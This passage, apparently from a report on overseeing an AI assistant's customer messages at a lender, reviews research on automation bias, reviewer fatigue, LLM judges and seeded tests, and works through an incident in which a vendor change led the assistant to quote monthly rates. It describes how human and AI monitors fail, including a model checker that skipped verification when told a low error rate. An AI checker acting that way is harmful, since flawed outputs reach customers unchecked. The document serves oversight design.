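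Satisfaction is a poor guide to how well someone checks. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) gave 639 students an AI-written report with 12 planted errors. The students' satisfaction was unrelated to how many errors they caught, so the lender would learn little by asking its readers whether they are happy with their work.

#### Trust

Several studies link trust in an AI system to weaker checking. In Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues' *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), 56 hospital staff who regularly drafted documents with AI said they checked 70% of the drafts line by line. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, although 36 of the 56 had already come across an error that could have affected a patient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes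 when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who got sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

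Expertise seems to help more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of over-reliance, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own job. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. The lender's compliance staff know the lending rules, which should help, but only a seeded test can show how many violations they miss.

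#### Fatigue and habit

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests can wear people down until they approve without thinking. Direct evidence that people tire is mixed. People who judged AI-assisted writing for *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) did no worse late in a session than early, but they were not looking for errors.

The evidence for a slow decline over months is better. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. However, the AI agents' code may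 have improved, and the researchers did not measure its quality.

#### What seems to help

Rotating readers between tasks is an easy precaution against habit. Each reader could grade refusal letters for two months and then move to repayment questions. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second look whenever one reviewer approves many items in a row.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) gives another reason to hide automatic verdicts from readers until they have recorded their own. People reviewing AI-made video adverts accepted 75% of an AI judge's findings about faulty product images, although only 46% of the judge's flags were right according to people who had not seen them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers faster with a tool that supplied supporting information than with only the source document, with no loss of overall accuracy, so the lender's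 labelling form could highlight the relevant lines of the loan record.

A warning from a second model may help once the reader has recorded a verdict. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who saw ChatGPT's recommendations. Those who also saw ChatGPT's known accuracy and a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three different model families scored higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

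AI checkers can also be too trusting. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a model review short financial briefs and told it that the writer made errors in 3% of them, when the true rate was 30%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When given the true rate, it let none through. An instruction to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. The lender should therefore leave any praise of the assistant out of its LLM judge's instructions.

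Between seeded tests, managers can watch for signs that reviewers' attention is fading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several, including shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate, fewer disagreements with the AI and fewer requests for more information. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cautions that no single behaviour reliably distinguishes good oversight from bad. A reader who speeds up may be getting careless or may just have learned the job, so the lender should respond with more seeded tests rather than a reprimand.

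### What a machine can take over

In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (November 2026), Ahmadi Achachlouei points out that people judge AI agents that help validate bank models by comparing their work with manual work, so the agents get credit for tidy digital records and automatic tests that would have helped without them. The study proposes two comparisons instead. The first compares manual practice with a workflow of fixed tests that uses no language model. The second adds one agent task to that workflow and credits the agent with detecting a fault only if the fixed tests had not already reported it.

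In a small trial, Ahmadi Achachlouei tested scripted stand-ins for agents on six versions of an invented credit-scoring model. The versions contained five faults, and the fixed tests reported three of them. One stand-in merely repeated those reports. It scored three out of five by the usual count, but zero out of two on the faults that the tests had missed. Three other stand-ins got the same scores. One always asked for more evidence, one also reported harmless differences as faults, and one believed whatever the developer wrote. Only the stand-in written to give ideal answers found the other two faults. The trial included no real agents, so the results support the scoring method but don't show whether agents are useful.

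If an agent finds a fault that a program could look for, the agent gets credit once, and a program takes over that check in the next round. At the lender, a program can already detect that a draft lacks an interest rate, so an agent that reports the missing rate adds nothing.

Ordinary software can draw the samples, send the seeds, compare the log with the email count, calculate the rates and remind people about overdue findings. An agent might sort violations by likely cause and draft the report. Ahmadi Achachlouei would not let agents decide how serious a finding is, approve a model or close a case, and the lender should leave those decisions to people too.

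People also have to keep reading randomly chosen drafts. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a search for errors in US food-aid payments. Even when the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect, fewer jurisdictions reached the target with AI-only review (21) than with a combined approach (27), in which ordinary review could also find errors in cases the AI had not flagged.

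An agent has to save enough staff time to cover its cost. Ahmadi Achachlouei gives the break-even point:

hours saved per job = (fixed cost / number of jobs + other cost per job) / staff cost per hour

If the agent has a fixed cost of $100,000 plus $100 per validation, and staff cost $150 an hour, it must save about 67 hours per validation to break even over ten validations, or 14 hours over 50. A lender with only a few AI uses would probably do better to pay staff for more reading time.

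Automated tests can be faulty. Earlier versions of the study's test kit passed all of their checks while containing nine defects between them. In one case, the comparison never ran the program it was supposed to test. Internal audit can look for this kind of failure by running the lender's tests on a deliberately broken gate.

### From a finding to a correction

Before it sees any results, the lender should write down its thresholds, who must hear about a breach, and how quickly. The numbers here are invented.

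| Trigger | Who hears, and how soon | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Violations above the control chart's limit | Head of checking and customer service, same day | Regrade the reference drafts and sort the violations by rule |
| Gate catches fewer than 40 of 50 seeds | Chief risk officer, next working day | Staff read the riskiest messages until someone repairs the gate |
| More than 100 customers got the same misleading statement | Chief risk officer, same day; risk committee, within a week | Halt that type of message and start corrections |
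| Fault seems to come from the rented model | Producer, within two working days | Send examples, dates and version names, and ask what changed |

A gate that really catches 90% of violations would score below 40 in only about one test in 100, so false alarms would be rare. But a gate that had slipped to 80% would score below 40 in only about four tests in ten, so the lender should also look at the combined results of several tests.

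#### A month in which the rate doubles

Suppose the lender's readers grade 250 drafts a week and usually find seven or eight violations.

- **7 May.** They find 15. This is just within the limit for a single week, so nobody acts.
- **14 May.** The total is 30 in 500 drafts, above the limit of 26. The readers regrade the reference drafts and flag as many as usual, so they have not become stricter. About half the violations are of a new kind. Where the rule requires the annual interest rate, 7.9%, the assistant has written the monthly rate, 0.66%. The gate's program only looks for a percentage, so it has passed them all.
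- **15 May.** The head of checking halts every message that quotes a payment. Customers get a template with their balance and a promise that a person will reply. The lender sends the producer 20 examples. Its private prompts show the same change, although the model's version name is unchanged.
- **18 May.** Engineers make the gate compare each quoted rate with the loan record. It catches 49 of 50 new seeds of this kind, and the head of checking lifts the halt.
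- **20 May.** A program searches the log and finds 1,450 customers who received a monthly rate. All of them get a correction. Staff phone the 200 who have since agreed to a loan or changed their repayments, and let them reconsider at no cost.
- **25 May.** The producer replies that it changed a default setting on 1 May. The lender's engineers now set that value themselves, and the assistant goes back to quoting annual rates in June.

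The month's sample ends with 60 violations in 1,000 drafts, or 6%. The risk committee should see both that figure and the lower one for messages sent after the gate's repair. It should also ask why the earlier seeds didn't reveal the problem. They had all left out the rate, so nobody had tested the gate on a wrong rate.

#### A second supplier

In this example the producer answered within ten days. If it had refused, the lender could have threatened to leave, but the threat would have had little effect if the lender had no workable alternative. Templates and a few trained staff can fill in for several days, but they can't do so for several months.

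Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so a signed contract with a second supplier is not enough. The lender could run its 750 private prompts through the second model every quarter and use it to write all the reminders for one day twice a year. It also has to confirm that the second supplier does not rent the same model from the same producer.

### How a checking function loses its independence

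A checking function can lose its independence even if it keeps its staff, budget and title. This can happen when managers change thresholds after seeing the results. After May, customer service might argue that 6% is normal for a growing product and ask for a higher limit. Some such changes are justified, so the lender should look at the pattern over a year by counting how many threshold changes came within 30 days of a breach, and how many of those loosened the limit. If four changes out of five did both, the limits no longer constrain anyone. A simple remedy is to delay new thresholds until the next quarter.

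The audited unit might also weaken findings by rewording them. "1,450 customers received a monthly rate in place of the annual one" could become "the presentation of rates could be clearer" after customer service comments on the draft. The unit should be able to correct facts, but the checkers should keep their first version. Internal audit can then count the findings that lost a number or dropped in severity between the first version and the last. A rise from two in 20 findings to nine in 20 would need an explanation.

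Dependence on the producer's tools develops more slowly. The producer may offer a free dashboard, then a free LLM judge, and after a year the checkers may no longer know how to work without them. To measure this dependence, the team can try once a quarter to reproduce 100 of last month's verdicts with all the producer's services switched off, and record the share it can reproduce. Readers can also hand over their judgement to AI unofficially. In Fan and Chang's logs, students who tended to rely on AI asked it to do the evaluation they were supposed to do themselves. The lender should therefore check whether its readers paste drafts into a chatbot, and have them grade some drafts without AI help.

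### Whether the function is worth its cost

Suppose the lender blocks a draft only if two automatic checks flag it, and staff then read the blocked drafts. At $30 an hour, a month of checking costs about $12,700.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers grade 1,000 random drafts | 100 | $3,000 |
| Staff read the blocked drafts | 134 | $4,020 |
| LLM judges | n/a | $320 |
| Back-checks and seeds | 20 | $600 |
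| One person keeps the inventory and follows up findings | 160 | $4,800 |

The gate stops about 2,430 violations a month in this arrangement, at a little over $5 each. Correcting a violation afterwards takes 30 minutes, or $15. If every violation led to a complaint, the function would save the lender $36,000 a month in corrections. But many borrowers never notice, and if only one violation in ten led to a complaint, the saving would be about $3,600. Counting only the lender's own costs and savings, the function pays for itself only if more than about a third of the violations would lead to complaints.

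Lijo recommends reporting the break-even price of an error and letting readers judge whether the real price is higher. The break-even price here is about $5. A clumsy reminder may do less harm than that, but a borrower who mistakes 0.66% for the annual rate could easily lose far more, even if the lender never hears of it. The random reading itself stops hardly any violations, but it gives early warning. In May it cost $3,000, and another month of the same fault would have misled about 3,000 more customers.

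The lender can also use the break-even point to decide where staff should read every message. Reading a message takes three minutes and correcting an error later takes 30, so reading saves time if more than 10% of the messages are bad, or 20% if readers catch only half the errors. Only 3% of random drafts are bad, which is well below either threshold, but 36% of the drafts flagged by one automatic check are bad, so those are worth reading. If a false reason for a refusal took ten hours to put right, reading every refusal letter would save time once more than 0.5% contained an error, assuming readers caught every one. By Lijo's rule of thumb, the lender would need about 600 letters in a row without an error before it could claim to be below that rate and stop reading them all. A mistake in a meeting summary takes five minutes to fix, so reading every summary would save time only if more than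 60% were wrong.
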